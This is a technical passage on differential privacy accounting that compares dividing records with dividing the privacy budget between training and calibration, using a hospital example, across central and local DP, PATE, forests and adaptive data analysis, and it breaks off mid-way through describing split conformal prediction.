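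The sequential rules above assume that the hospital fixes the budget of each step in advance. But it may want to train a model, see how good it is, and only then decide how much budget to use for calibration. Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this in 2016. A privacy filter stops the analysis before the next step would exceed a fixed budget. A privacy odometer has no fixed limit and gives a running upper bound on the total privacy loss. Odometers are harder to build because the bound must hold whenever the analyst chooses to stop.

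For GDP, the filter lets the analyst choose each μ adaptively without using extra privacy budget. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that if the sum of the squared μ values never exceeds B², the whole interaction satisfies B-GDP, even when each μ depends on earlier outputs. The proof uses a hypothetical plan in which, after every step, the analyst puts all the remaining budget into one last Gaussian release. The expected loss of this plan never rises, whatever the analyst does next. So a hospital with a budget of 1 that trains at μ = 0.8 has exactly 0.6 left for calibration, and can decide how to use it after seeing the model. Filters for pure and Rényi DP also require no extra budget.

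Exact numerical accounting can fail when the analyst chooses steps based on earlier outputs. Tran and colleagues and Regehr and colleagues independently proved in 2026 that a filter that computes the exact total so far and stops at the budget can still allow the budget to be exceeded. Suppose the analyst has two options for the second step, one more revealing to an attacker who tolerates few false alarms and the other to an attacker who tolerates many. Either option stays within the budget if it is fixed beforehand, but the combination can exceed the budget if the analyst chooses according to the first output. Tran and colleagues built such a case from the random-batch Gaussian steps of DP-SGD, with half the records in each batch. One option consisted of two steps with μ = 2, and the other of one step with μ = 0.1 and one with μ = 10.

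Regehr and colleagues showed that the filter is safe for every budget if and only if any two possible sequences of steps can be ranked, with one at least as private as the other at all false-alarm rates. Gaussian steps meet this condition, but most mixtures do not. They also showed that when the filter fails, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. Their improved GDP filter allows, on average, about 1.57 times as many pure DP queries as the plain one when the queries are many and small.

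A hospital that fixes its DP-SGD settings and calibration budget in advance can safely use a numerical accountant. If it adjusts the noise or batch size during training in response to results, it needs a Rényi or GDP filter, which gives a somewhat looser privacy bound.

A hospital that trains a poor model and discards it has normally still used its privacy budget, because someone saw the result. Hartmann and colleagues avoid this in one special case by putting a private test between the training and the analyst. In their example, the algorithm trains a logistic regression at ε₁ and then measures its error on separate records with a smaller budget ε₂. If the noisy error is too high, the algorithm withholds the model, and the total privacy loss is ε₂ instead of ε₁. Proofs in this area are easy to get wrong. When Hartmann and colleagues checked their composition theorem with the proof assistant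 Lean, they found an error in an earlier version that every author and reviewer had missed.

### Separate accounts for people and for blocks of data

The rules so far assume the worst case for every patient. DP-SGD scales its noise to the longest allowed gradient, C, but many records have much shorter gradients. A record whose gradient is a quarter of C shifts the output a quarter as much, so its privacy loss in that step is μ/4 instead of μ. Because the squares of these losses add up across steps, the record could take part in 16 such steps with the same total privacy loss as one full step.

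Individual accounting, which Tran and colleagues credit to Feldman and Zrnic in 2021, tracks the total privacy loss of each record separately. When a record reaches its limit, the algorithm leaves it out of later steps. This allows longer training under the same privacy guarantee. Records that the model fits well stay in training longest because their gradients are small. But the totals depend on the data, so the hospital cannot publish them without using more of the privacy budget.

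A growing dataset offers another way to conserve the privacy budget. Sage, a machine-learning platform that Lécuyer and colleagues described in 2019, divides incoming data into blocks, for instance by day, and gives each block its own budget. Training a model on some blocks uses up budget only in those blocks. Regehr and colleagues describe this as an advanced version of parallel composition.

Suppose the hospital gives each month's admissions a budget of μ = 1. A model trained on January to March at μ = 0.6 leaves 0.8 in each of those months. A second model, trained on February to April at μ = 0.8, uses up the budgets for February and March and leaves January with 0.8 and April with 0.6. The hospital then stops training on February and March, while each new month of admissions adds a new budget. The conditions for parallel composition still apply, so a patient who returns in a later month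 has records in two blocks and loses privacy in both. The hospital also needs a filter for each block, because it chooses each model based on the results of earlier ones.

### Why no accounting rule allows unlimited reuse

A better accounting rule can give a tighter bound on the privacy loss from reusing records, but it cannot eliminate that loss. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that anyone who receives accurate enough counts for enough random groups can reconstruct most of the dataset. Suppose an attacker knows who is in each group and sees a published count of how many members returned to hospital. If a guess at the whole dataset is wrong about a sizeable fraction of the n patients, its counts for some groups will be off by an amount of order √n. If the errors in all the published counts are much smaller than √n, the attacker can rule out every such guess, and any guess that remains is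 right about most patients.

Suppose a hospital with n = 10,000 patients publishes L counts under GDP with a total of μ = 1. Each count gets μ = 1/√L, so its noise has a standard deviation of √L. If the hospital publishes 10,000 counts, as many as it has patients, the standard deviation is 100, which equals √n. This attack stops working at about that scale of noise, so no better accounting could let the hospital privately publish that many counts with errors of only a few patients.

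Zhang, Campbell and colleagues studied an attacker who averages L noisy copies of one statistic that share a fixed privacy budget. Under zCDP accounting, the extra noise on each copy cancels the benefit of averaging, and under basic composition the average is less accurate than a single release. More releases improve reconstruction only if they add new information, for example by covering different groups of patients or measuring different features.

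## Is it better to divide the records or the budget?

It is usually better to divide the budget. Dividing the records raises both terms of the error, because both depend on the number of records, while dividing the budget raises only the privacy term. The size of the advantage depends on the composition rule.

### Two equal steps

Cho and Awan make the comparison with a short calculation. A step that uses all n records and the whole budget has an error of about A/√n + B/(nε). If the hospital trains on half its records and calibrates on the other half, each step keeps the full ε but has only n/2 records, and its error is

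√2 · A/√n + 2B/(nε).

If both steps use all the records and the hospital accounts for them in GDP, each step runs at μ/√2 and has an error of

A/√n + √2 · B/(nμ).

For the same budget μ, the error under data splitting is exactly √2 times the error under budget splitting, or about 41% higher. This holds at every sample size and for any A, B and μ.

Basic composition is less generous. It gives each step ε/2, so the error is

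A/√n + 2B/(nε).

The privacy term is now as large as under data splitting, and only the statistical term improves.

The table uses A = 1, B = 10 and a total budget of μ = 1. For basic composition it uses μ = 0.5 per step, close to the 0.52 that each of two Gaussian steps actually gets under this rule.

| n | Divide the records | Divide the budget, basic composition | Divide the budget, GDP | Error from dividing the records, relative to basic composition |
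|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.083 | 1.000 | 0.766 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.241 | 1.14 |
| 400 | 0.121 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.0161 | 0.0120 | 0.0114 | 1.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00143 | 0.00102 | 0.00101 | 1.41 |

Under basic composition, using all the data has an advantage of close to a factor of √2 in large samples, but the advantage disappears as the privacy term becomes dominant. Under GDP, the advantage is a factor of √2 in every row.

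The privacy term depends on the product nμ, so a step with half the records needs a budget of 2μ to keep the term the same. Under GDP, sharing the records with one other step reduces a step's μ by only a factor of √2. Data splitting avoids this reduction, but the budget it saves is too small to make up for the missing records.

Budget splitting also needs fewer patients to reach the same error. With 10,000 records, it achieves an error of 0.0114, and a hospital that divides its records would need about 18,700 to match that. The hospital would need 156 records to match budget splitting on 100. The ratio between the two record counts is always between √2, when the privacy term dominates the error, and 2, when the statistical term does.

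These figures are excess risks. If the best model in the class has a loss of 0.3, a hospital with 10,000 records would see its total loss fall from 0.316 to 0.311, a difference it might not notice. For a hospital with 100 records, the total would fall from 0.64 to 0.54.

For strongly convex losses, both terms are squared, so the factor is 2 instead of √2. Estimating an average is the simplest case. Suppose the hospital publishes two averages, and a single record has variance v in each. If it uses half the records for each average, the expected squared error of each is 2v/n + 4/(nμ)². If it uses all the records for both and splits the budget, the error is v/n + 2/(nμ)², which is half as large. These formulas are exact, so the comparison does not rely on bounds.

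Researchers tried both arrangements well before GDP existed. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) privately selects features and then trains a private naive Bayes classifier on them. When the two steps ran on separate records, each with the full budget, average accuracy was very close to that of always predicting the most common class. This result covers only one combination of selection method and classifier, so it shows that dividing the records can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often it does.

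In *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same reason as Cho and Awan for using all the records. Privacy noise grows as the sample shrinks, so splitting the records makes prediction sets wider than necessary. Their stated composition rule adds the ε values, and under that rule using all the records improves training only through the statistical term.

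### Unequal shares

A hospital might prefer to give most of its records to training. Suppose training gets a share s of the records and the full budget. Its error is

A/√(sn) + B/(snμ).

Now suppose that training uses all the records and gets a share s of μ², which means it runs at √s · μ. Its error is

A/√n + B/(√s · nμ),

which is smaller by a factor of exactly 1/√s. Calibration gets the remaining share, 1 − s, and improves by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). The two steps stay within the total budget because sμ² + (1 − s)μ² = μ².

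If the budget were divided under basic composition, training would use all the records with a budget of sε. Its privacy term would be the same as if it used a share s of the records with the full budget ε, and its statistical term would be smaller.

So for any division of the records, some division of the budget does at least as well on both steps. The hospital does not have to weigh model quality against calibration, because neither gets worse. This holds even if A and B differ between the steps, since each step is compared only with itself.

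Zhang, Li and colleagues used a 90/10 division. If a hospital divides its 10,000 records that way and trains on 9,000 of them, the model's error is 0.0117 when A = 1, B = 10 and μ = 1. Training on all 10,000 records at μ = 0.95 gives an error of 0.0111, which is 5% lower.

The effect on calibration is larger. Suppose the hospital's prediction sets contain the true answer 90% of the time, and the hospital has to estimate that figure. With 1,000 records at μ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.0095 for the sampling error and 0.001 for the privacy noise. With all 10,000 records at μ = 0.32, both are about 3.2 times smaller, at 0.003 and 0.00032. This assumes that the records used for training are as good for calibration as fresh ones.

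### More than two steps

If the hospital runs k steps, data splitting gives each one n/k records and budget splitting under GDP gives each one μ/√k:

| Arrangement | Error of each step |
|---|---|
| Divide the records | √k · A/√n + kB/(nμ) |
| Divide the budget, basic composition | A/√n + kB/(nμ) |
| Divide the budget, GDP | A/√n + √k · B/(nμ) |

Under GDP, using all the records is better by a factor of exactly √k. For 10,000 records with A = 1, B = 10 and μ = 1, the errors are:

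| Steps | Divide the records | Divide the budget, basic composition | Divide the budget, GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 25 | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.020 |

The first few reuses are nearly free. Going from one step to four raises the error of each by 9%, because the privacy term doubles from a very low level. The privacy term catches up with the statistical term when √k · B/(nμ) = A/√n, which gives

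k = n(μA/B)².

In the example, the two terms are equal at 100 steps under GDP and at 10 steps under basic composition. In general, the number of steps at which they are equal under basic composition is the square root of the number under GDP.

This k is the sample size divided by the crossover, here 10,000/100 = 100. It is proportional to n and to μ², so a hospital that halves its budget can run only a quarter as many steps before the privacy term is as large as the sampling term. Lowering μ from 1 to 0.1 reduces k from 100 to 1.

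Larger models also allow fewer reuses. In the convex bounds, B/A is about √d, so k is about nμ²/d. With 10,000 records and μ = 1, that is about 100 steps for a model with 100 parameters and one step for a model with 10,000.

### How to divide the budget

Splitting the budget equally is rarely best. Suppose privacy noise adds an error of a/μ₁ to training and b/μ₂ to calibration, where μ₁ and μ₂ are their privacy budgets. The coefficient a depends on the number of records and parameters, and on how much the hospital cares about training errors relative to calibration errors. The statistical error terms do not depend on the budget, so they do not affect the best split.

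At the best allocation, moving a little budget from one step to the other cannot reduce the total error. If ε adds, taking a small amount h from training raises its error by about ah/ε₁², and giving h to calibration lowers its error by about bh/ε₂². Setting these equal gives

ε₁ : ε₂ = √a : √b.

Under GDP, the quantity that adds is μ². Taking h from μ₁² raises the training error by about ah/(2μ₁³), so the condition is a/μ₁³ = b/μ₂³, and

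μ₁ : μ₂ = a^(1/3) : b^(1/3).

The smallest total errors are (√a + √b)²/ε and (a^(2/3) + b^(2/3))^(3/2)/μ.

Suppose that, at the same privacy budget, noise adds eight times as much error in training as in calibration, so a = 8 and b = 1. If the ε values add, training should get 74% of the total ε. The total error is then 14.7/ε, compared with 18/ε for equal shares. Under GDP, training should get 0.89μ and calibration 0.45μ, for a total error of 11.2/μ, compared with 12.7/μ for equal shares.

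A better allocation helps most when the privacy term is large. In the running example, raising the training budget from 0.71 to 0.89 lowers the training error by 12% with 100 records, but by less than 3% with 10,000.

The exponent also depends on the measure of error. If the hospital minimises the sum of squared errors, the noise costs a/μ₁² and b/μ₂², and the best ratios change:

| What the hospital minimises | Ratio of ε₁ to ε₂ when ε adds | Ratio of μ₁ to μ₂ under GDP |
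|---|---|---|
| Sum of errors | √a : √b | a^(1/3) : b^(1/3) |
| Sum of squared errors | a^(1/3) : b^(1/3) | a^(1/4) : b^(1/4) |

Researchers have derived several of these rules for other problems. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns private values that AI agents release over a conversation, derives the square-root rule for Laplace noise. In its experiments at ε = 0.1, the fitted exponent was 0.50 for all three mechanisms tested.

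*Accurate and Efficient Private Release of Datacubes and Contingency Tables* (2012) derives the cube-root rule for tables of counts. By parallel composition, every cell of a table can use that table's whole share of ε, while the shares of different tables add. If the hospital publishes one table with 1,000 cells and one overall total, the cube-root rule gives the table ten times as much ε as the total and makes the sum of the variances about a third of what equal shares would give. Under (ε, δ)-DP with Gaussian noise, the best allocation reduces the sum by a factor of about 1.9 compared with equal shares.

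Zhang, Campbell and colleagues find the same cube root for an attacker's error. They consider a set of averages that include a given person and a set that exclude them, and allocate one total ε across both sets to minimise the squared error in estimating that person's value.

In *When to Spend Privacy*, Biccari and Song (2026) apply the idea to the individual steps of DP-SGD. They measure the expected squared distance between the final model and the model the same training would have produced without noise. In a linear approximation of training, this distance is the sum of a_t/ρ_t over the steps t, where ρ_t is the zCDP budget of step t and a_t measures how far noise added at that step shifts the final model. The best ρ_t is proportional to √a_t. Since ρ = μ²/2, the best μ_t is proportional to the fourth root of a_t, which is the rule in the table.

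In their experiments, the gain over equal shares varied widely. On a classifier for images of clothing, trained at a constant learning rate, an optimised allocation changed the squared distance by less than 0.02%. On a logistic regression it reduced the distance by 1% to 1.8%. When the learning rate jumped partway through training, the reduction was about 27%, because noise at a step with a high learning rate moves the model further. A simple rule that made each step's ρ proportional to its learning rate did equally well there, so the hospital would not have needed the optimisation.

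The 2014 feature-selection experiments gave similar results. Two of the selection methods had much lower sensitivity than the others and needed only about 0.2 of the budget for the best accuracy.

### What the comparison assumes

**Calibration must still work on reused records.** The calculation treats calibration on the training records like calibration on new ones, but a threshold set from training errors can be too low. Cho and Awan correct for this by raising the rank of the threshold by an amount of order √n. As a share of the n records, the correction is of order 1/√n, like the statistical term, so it can offset part or all of the gain from using the full data. The formulas above leave it out.

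The factor of √2 is the ratio of two upper bounds, so it applies to the actual errors only if both bounds are loose by about the same factor. The ratio is unchanged if both bounds are five times too high, but if one is closer to the true error than the other, a factor of 1.41 can easily disappear. The theorem of Bassily and colleagues has a constant of 10, and the matching lower bound establishes only the rate, so the two together cannot settle a comparison this close.

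Gopi, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*, prove a bound with smaller constants. Their learner is the exponential mechanism with an added penalty on large parameters. With the best settings, their results give an excess risk of at most

√2 · GD · √(1/n + d/(nμ)²),

where D is the largest distance between two candidate models and G limits how much the gradients of two records can differ. Halving n here raises the bound by √2 more than dividing μ by √2 does, so the comparison comes out the same. But this is still an upper bound, and it covers only convex losses.

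The 1/ε in the privacy term is also an approximation for small budgets. Gopi and colleagues' bound on the training loss shrinks only like 1/√ε once ε exceeds log(1/δ), which is 11.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Halving such a large ε multiplies the privacy term by √2 instead of 2, so the basic-composition formula overstates how much dividing the budget increases that term.

**Choosing the allocation from the private records uses privacy budget.** If the hospital trained three models with different allocations and kept the best, all three runs would use its budget. Under GDP, each run would need √3 times as much noise, a 73% increase, while the best allocation in the example with a = 8 and b = 1 reduced the error from noise by only 12%. Biccari and Song allow the hospital either to fix the allocation using only public or simulated data, which uses no budget, or to choose it with a private algorithm and count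 the privacy loss of that choice. Their experiments used separate public records, and the 27% reduction remained when they perturbed those records and recomputed the allocation. They did not test public data that differed greatly from the private data. A GDP filter also lets the hospital set the calibration budget after it has seen the trained model.

A rough guess at the ratio of a to b is usually enough. In the example, where the true ratio is 8, a hospital that assumed a ratio of 1 would have a total noise error 14% above the minimum, and one that assumed 64 would have an error 11% above it.

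## When is it better to divide the records?

Dividing the records lowers the error when a smaller sample reduces accuracy less than a smaller privacy budget would. This is rare when a hospital holds everyone's raw data, but common in local differential privacy, where each person adds noise to their data before sending it so that nobody has to trust the hospital.

### When each person adds the noise

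Under ε-local differential privacy, any report a person might send is at most e^ε times as likely with one true answer as with another. The simplest method is randomised response. The hospital asks each patient whether they returned within a month. Each gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. The hospital knows how often answers are false, so it can correct the total. The noise in the corrected share has a variance of

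e^ε / ((e^ε − 1)² · n),

which is close to 1/(nε²) when ε is small. For questions with many possible answers, a standard method has four times this variance.

With 10,000 patients and ε = 1, the noise in the local model has a standard deviation of 0.0096. If a trusted hospital added Laplace noise to the true share instead, the standard deviation would be only 0.00014. The local model is noisier because every patient adds noise and those errors only partly cancel, whereas the hospital adds noise once.

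Now suppose the hospital has m questions. It can divide the patients into m groups and ask each group one question at the full ε. Each estimate then comes from n/m patients, so its noise variance is m times as large. Or it can ask every patient every question at ε/m, which multiplies the variance by about m². Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Multi-Dimensional Range Queries under Local Differential Privacy*, call the first approach the principle of dividing users.

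Du, Liu and colleagues (2021) compare the two variances in their paper on *AHEAD*, a method for estimating how many people fall within a given range. The factor e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² in the variance equals 1/g(ε)², where g(ε) = e^(ε/2) − e^(−ε/2). Since g starts at zero and gets steeper as ε grows, g(ε/m) is smaller than g(ε)/m. Dividing the budget therefore multiplies the variance by more than m² at every ε, while dividing the people multiplies it by exactly m.

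With four questions and ε = 1, dividing the budget gives a typical error of 0.040. Dividing the patients gives 0.019 from noise, plus a sampling error because each question goes to only 2,500 of the 10,000 patients. Yang and colleagues give the variance of that sampling error as f(1 − f)(m − 1)/(n − 1), where f is the true share. At f = 0.2, the sampling error raises the total only to 0.020.

The sampling error does not depend on ε, so with a large enough budget it outweighs the noise. For two yes-or-no questions with a true share of 20%, these formulas imply that asking every patient both questions is more accurate when ε is above about 3.8.

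Wang, Li and Jha (2017) compared the two approaches in *Locally Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Identification*, which studies how to find the most common values in a population, such as the most visited web addresses. In one existing method, each user split ε between a report on their whole value and a report on a single bit of it. Wang and colleagues instead set aside 10% of the users for the whole-value reports. On a million simulated users at ε = 1.2, this raised the share of the most common values that the method found from under 0.2 to nearly 0.8.

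Even so, each extra group requires more people. Wang and colleagues calculate that at e^ε = 10 it takes about 4.4 million people to detect a value that 0.1% of them hold. Asking four such questions would take about 18 million people split into four groups, or about 106 million if everyone answered all four, each at a quarter of the budget.

### With a trusted hospital, and with better accounting

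A trusted hospital needs the same amount of noise to protect a count no matter how many patients it covers. If the hospital counts only one of m groups, it has to multiply the noisy count by m to estimate the total, which increases the noise variance by a factor of m². Dividing the privacy budget ε by m increases the variance by the same factor. Dividing the patients also adds sampling error, so Yang and colleagues recommend dividing the budget.

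The two choices are equivalent in this setting only if the sampling error is small, though Wang and colleagues describe them as generally equivalent. With 10,000 patients, four groups, ε = 1 and a true share of 20%, the sampling error is about 0.007 and the noise is about 0.0006.

These comparisons assume that ε adds up across questions. The table shows how much the noise variance of each answer grows with m questions, including when the noise is Gaussian and the hospital uses GDP accounting.

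| Who adds the noise | Divide the people | Divide the budget, ε adds | Divide the budget, GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted hospital | m², plus sampling error | m² | m |
| Each person | m, plus sampling error | more than m² | m |

In the local model, better accounting removes the extra factor of m but not the whole gap, because the guarantee now needs a small δ, which raises the noise by a constant factor. Under the advanced composition theorem, each of m reports gets ε/(√m · (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))). At δ = 10⁻⁵ and small ε, the variance is about 34m times that of one report at the full ε. The multiple is m² when the ε values simply add, and m when the hospital divides the people. Gaussian accounting lowers the 34 to about 14 at ε = 1, which is still worse than dividing the people.

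Bell, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Private Protocols for U-Statistics in the Local Model and Beyond*, compared the choices for a harder statistic, the AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who returned than to a random patient who did not. Their method arranges the possible scores in a tree of intervals with α levels, and each level needs its own reports. The squared error has these orders:

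| Arrangement | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Every patient reports on every level, ε adds | α³/(nε²) |
| Every patient reports on every level, advanced composition | α² log(1/δ)/(nε²) |
| Each patient reports on one level | α²/(nε²) |

The last row measures the error against the population the patients come from. With 1,024 possible scores, α is 10, which is less than ln(1/δ) = 11.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so, ignoring constants, advanced composition does not help in this case.

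An experiment by Bell and colleagues on about 246,000 hotel ratings suggests that the constant matters in practice. They estimated how closely two kinds of rating agree, a statistic that requires comparing pairs of users. Each pair computed its comparison in a simulated cryptographic protocol and added noise to the result. Comparing all pairs under advanced composition gave the largest error of the methods they tested. At ε of 2 or less, limiting each user to one comparison at the full budget gave the lowest error, by roughly a factor of ten. With larger budgets, a few comparisons per user did better than one.

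### Forests of private trees

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into leaves using a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 70, and predicts the average outcome of the training patients in the same leaf. A private tree adds noise to each leaf, and leaves with few patients need more noise.

In *Balance is key*, Consul and Williamson (2020) split the records at each tree node near a private estimate of the median, which kept the leaves about equally full. They gave each of ten trees a separate tenth of the records, so by parallel composition every tree could use the whole ε.

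| Dataset | Measure | Their best version | Private trees with random questions | Ordinary forest, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use, ε = 10 | Mean squared error | 0.0085 | 0.0087 | 0.0063 |
| Banknotes, ε = 2 | Accuracy | 91% | 68% | 99% |

These results do not isolate the effect of dividing the records, because the methods also choose their questions differently. Consul and Williamson also trained forests in which every tree used all the records. They report similar trends for both kinds of forest, with deeper trees working best, but plot them separately and give no direct numerical comparison. They expect disjoint subsets to do well on larger datasets.

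With their settings, dividing the records and dividing the privacy budget seem to add about the same noise. The energy data has about 17,800 training records, so each of ten trees gets about 1,780, and a tree with 64 leaves has about 28 records per leaf. Half of ε = 10 goes to the leaves, so the noise in each leaf's average has a scale of 2/(28 × 5), or 0.014. If every tree used all the records, each leaf would hold about 278 records but get a tenth of the ε, and the scale would again be 0.014.

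Dividing the records also adds little sampling error here, because the forest averages its ten trees and so its prediction still draws on all the records. A training step and a calibration step do different jobs, so their results can't be averaged to make up for each step using fewer records.

Under GDP with Gaussian noise, the full-data trees would need only about a third as much noise (1/√10), so dividing the budget would beat dividing the records instead of tying with it. Dividing the records would still make the trees more varied, which Consul and Williamson count as a benefit.

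### Teachers that vote

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), introduced by Papernot, Abadi and colleagues in 2016, depends on dividing the records. The hospital could divide its records into 100 parts and train an ordinary, non-private model, called a teacher, on each. For each unlabelled public example, it would count the teachers' votes, add noise to the counts and release only the winning label. It would then train a new model, the student, on these labelled examples and publish it.

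Alice's record is in only one part, so it can change at most one teacher's vote. If the hospital wants 100 labels at a total of μ = 1, each label gets μ = 0.1, and the noise on the vote count has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose 80 of the 100 teachers predict that a patient will return. The noise changes the label only if it removes more than 30 votes, which happens about 0.1% of the time. If 60 teachers predict a return, the noise changes the label 16% of the time.

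If every teacher had trained on all 10,000 records, Alice's record could in principle change all 100 votes. The noise would need a standard deviation of 1,000, and the labels would be little better than random guesses. So within PATE, dividing the records greatly lowers the error. The hospital can't divide the budget among the teachers instead, because they train without differential privacy. It does divide the budget among the labels, since they all depend on the same records.

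The drawback is that each teacher learns from only 100 records. More teachers would reduce the effect of the noise but leave each teacher with fewer records.

### A rule of exponents

Suppose the privacy part of the error is proportional to n^(−b) · ε^(−c), where n is the number of records and ε is the privacy budget. Dividing the records among m equal steps multiplies this error by m^b. Dividing the budget multiplies it by m^c if the steps' ε values add, or by m^(c/2) under GDP, with μ in place of ε. Dividing the records therefore gives the smaller privacy error if b < c when the ε values add, and if b < c/2 under GDP.

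| Problem | Privacy error | b | c | Smaller privacy error if ε adds | Smaller privacy error under GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex training | 1/(nε) | 1 | 1 | Tie | Divide the budget |
| Strongly convex training | 1/(nε)² | 2 | 2 | Tie | Divide the budget |
| An average in the local model | 1/(√n · ε) | 1/2 | 1 | Divide the records | Tie |

With a trusted hospital, the rates usually depend on n and ε only through the product nε, so b, the exponent on n, equals c, the exponent on ε. In the local model the rates depend on nε², so b is half of c.

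The rule covers only the privacy error. Dividing the records also raises the statistical error, typically by a factor of √m, so dividing the budget is better where the table shows a tie. When b is smaller, dividing the records is better only if it reduces the privacy error by more than it raises the statistical error. In the local example with two questions, the reduction is no longer large enough once ε exceeds 3.8.

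One bound for a trusted hospital favours dividing the records. For non-convex training in a practical amount of computing time, the bound of Ganesh and colleagues is about d/(ε log n), so b is close to 0. Going from 10,000 records to 5,000 raises the bound by 8%, while halving ε doubles it. But the bound is far too loose to describe the error of real networks, so it is weak evidence for dividing the records.

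### Practical reasons to divide

If one organisation trains the model and another calibrates it, dividing the records means they don't have to track a joint privacy budget. Each can use μ = 1 without knowing what the other did, provided that no patient appears in both sets. However, the error would usually be smaller if both used all the records and shared the budget. If the law or a contract keeps the two sets apart, dividing the records is the only option.

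Dividing the records helps when a proof needs independence. A model's errors on held-out records behave like its errors on new records, because the held-out records did not influence the model. This makes the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction easy to prove. Some proofs about DP-SGD use fresh records at each gradient step for a similar reason. But each step then has a smaller sample.

Dividing people can also make errors dependent. In the AUC method of Bell and colleagues, a patient who reports on one level of the tree cannot report on another, which links the errors at different levels. When error is measured against the patients in the sample, this makes the proven bound α times larger, no better than when every patient reports on every level and the ε values add up. The problem disappears when error is measured against the population, because each group is a separate random sample.

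**Data that arrives over time.** Suppose the hospital used its whole budget to train on 9,000 records, and 1,000 new patients have arrived since. It can calibrate only on the new records. If it had trained at μ = 0.95, it could use the remaining budget to calibrate on all 10,000 records, with about a third of the error. Keeping some budget in reserve is usually better than relying on new arrivals. But if patients or treatments have changed, old records may misrepresent future patients, and calibrating only on recent records can lower the error.

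In the local model, dividing people into groups works well when data is collected in stages. In AHEAD, one group reports on broad ranges, the noisy answers determine which ranges to divide further, and the next group reports on those. Each person reports once, at the full ε. Dividing people lowers the error, and nobody has to be available for a second round.

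## Can a private model be calibrated on the records that trained it?

A private model can be calibrated on the records that trained it, but usually only with a safety margin or with assumptions about how the model was trained. A model makes smaller errors on its training records than on new ones, so a threshold set on those records tends to be too low. Differential privacy limits the problem because no single record can change the model much, but the limit is weak at the privacy budgets people use in practice.

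### Why statisticians hold records out

A model that memorized every training patient's outcome would make no errors on the hospital's 10,000 records but could not predict the next patient's outcome. Real models overfit less than this, but still enough to affect calibration. In one of Cho and Awan's tests without privacy, prediction sets calibrated on the training records contained the true answer 83% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

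Held-out records avoid this, but only if the hospital uses them once. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Kaggle contests, where participants submit model after model to the same test set. A second, unused test set frequently shows that they have overfitted the first.

Suppose half of 10,000 patients return to hospital, and the hospital also has 100 random yes-or-no facts about each patient, each as likely to be yes as no. By chance, each fact agrees with the outcome slightly more or less than half the time, typically by 0.4 percentage points. The hospital reverses the facts that agree less than half the time and predicts by majority vote. On the same 10,000 records, the vote is right about 53% of the time with 100 facts and about 79% with 10,000. On new patients, it is right 50% of the time in both cases.

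The textbook remedy is to use fresh records for each of the k questions, which gives each answer an error of about √(k/n).

### Privacy as a limit on overfitting

Suppose training is (ε, δ)-DP when one record replaces another, and Alice is in the training data. If another patient takes her place, the probability of any given model changes by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Alice is now a new patient to the model. So the probability that the model errs on her as a new patient is at most e^ε times the probability that it errs on her as a training patient, plus δ. Averaged over all patients, this gives

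error rate on new patients ≤ e^ε · (error rate on training records) + δ.

If the error rate on the training records is 10%, the rate on new patients is at most 11.1% at ε = 0.1 and at most 27.2% at ε = 1.

Uniform stability, which Bassily and colleagues used to bound excess risk, also limits one record's influence, but only on the model's loss. Dwork and colleagues note that older notions of stability can fail when someone processes the output further or runs several stable algorithms in sequence. Differential privacy still holds in both cases, so it also limits one record's influence on a threshold or new question that the hospital derives from the model.

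This is the basis of adaptive data analysis, the study of how to answer a series of questions from one dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the hospital answers k questions about averages with Gaussian noise and a total budget of μ, each answer has noise of about √k/(nμ), and overfitting adds an error of roughly μ. Setting μ = k^(1/4)/√n makes these two errors equal, so the total error is of order k^(1/4)/√n.

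Bassily, Nissim and colleagues proved this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). Dwork and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of order k^(1/5)/n^(2/5). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error for 100 questions and 10,000 records is 0.1 for splitting the data, 0.063 under the earlier bound and 0.032 under the later one.

The best μ in this example is also about 0.032, far below the hospital's privacy budget of 1. A hospital with no privacy concerns would still add this much noise, because the noise makes the answers more accurate. At μ = 1, the same argument gives only a bound of order 1 on the overfitting error, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1.

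For k steps, the advantage over splitting is a factor of k^(1/4), which is only 1.19 for two steps, so constants can easily reverse it. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, report that the earlier bounds beat splitting only on enormous datasets. Their own proof keeps the same rate but has better constants, so private reuse beats splitting at much smaller sample sizes. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the best method also depends largely on the number of rounds, which is the length of the longest chain of questions that depend on one another. A hospital that trains once and calibrates once has a very short chain.

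Efficient randomised methods can answer about n² adaptive questions from n records. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after about n questions, up to a logarithmic factor. In the simplest case, the analyst simulates the method on every possible dataset and picks a question whose answer will rule out a sizeable fraction of them. After enough such questions, only the true dataset remains, and the analyst can ask a question that fits it by chance.

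### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs a threshold that lets through the true answer for a chosen share of new patients. The split version holds records out to find it. With a target of 90%, the hospital would:

1. Train a model on 5,000 records.
2. Give each of the other 5,000 patients a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that patient's true outcome.
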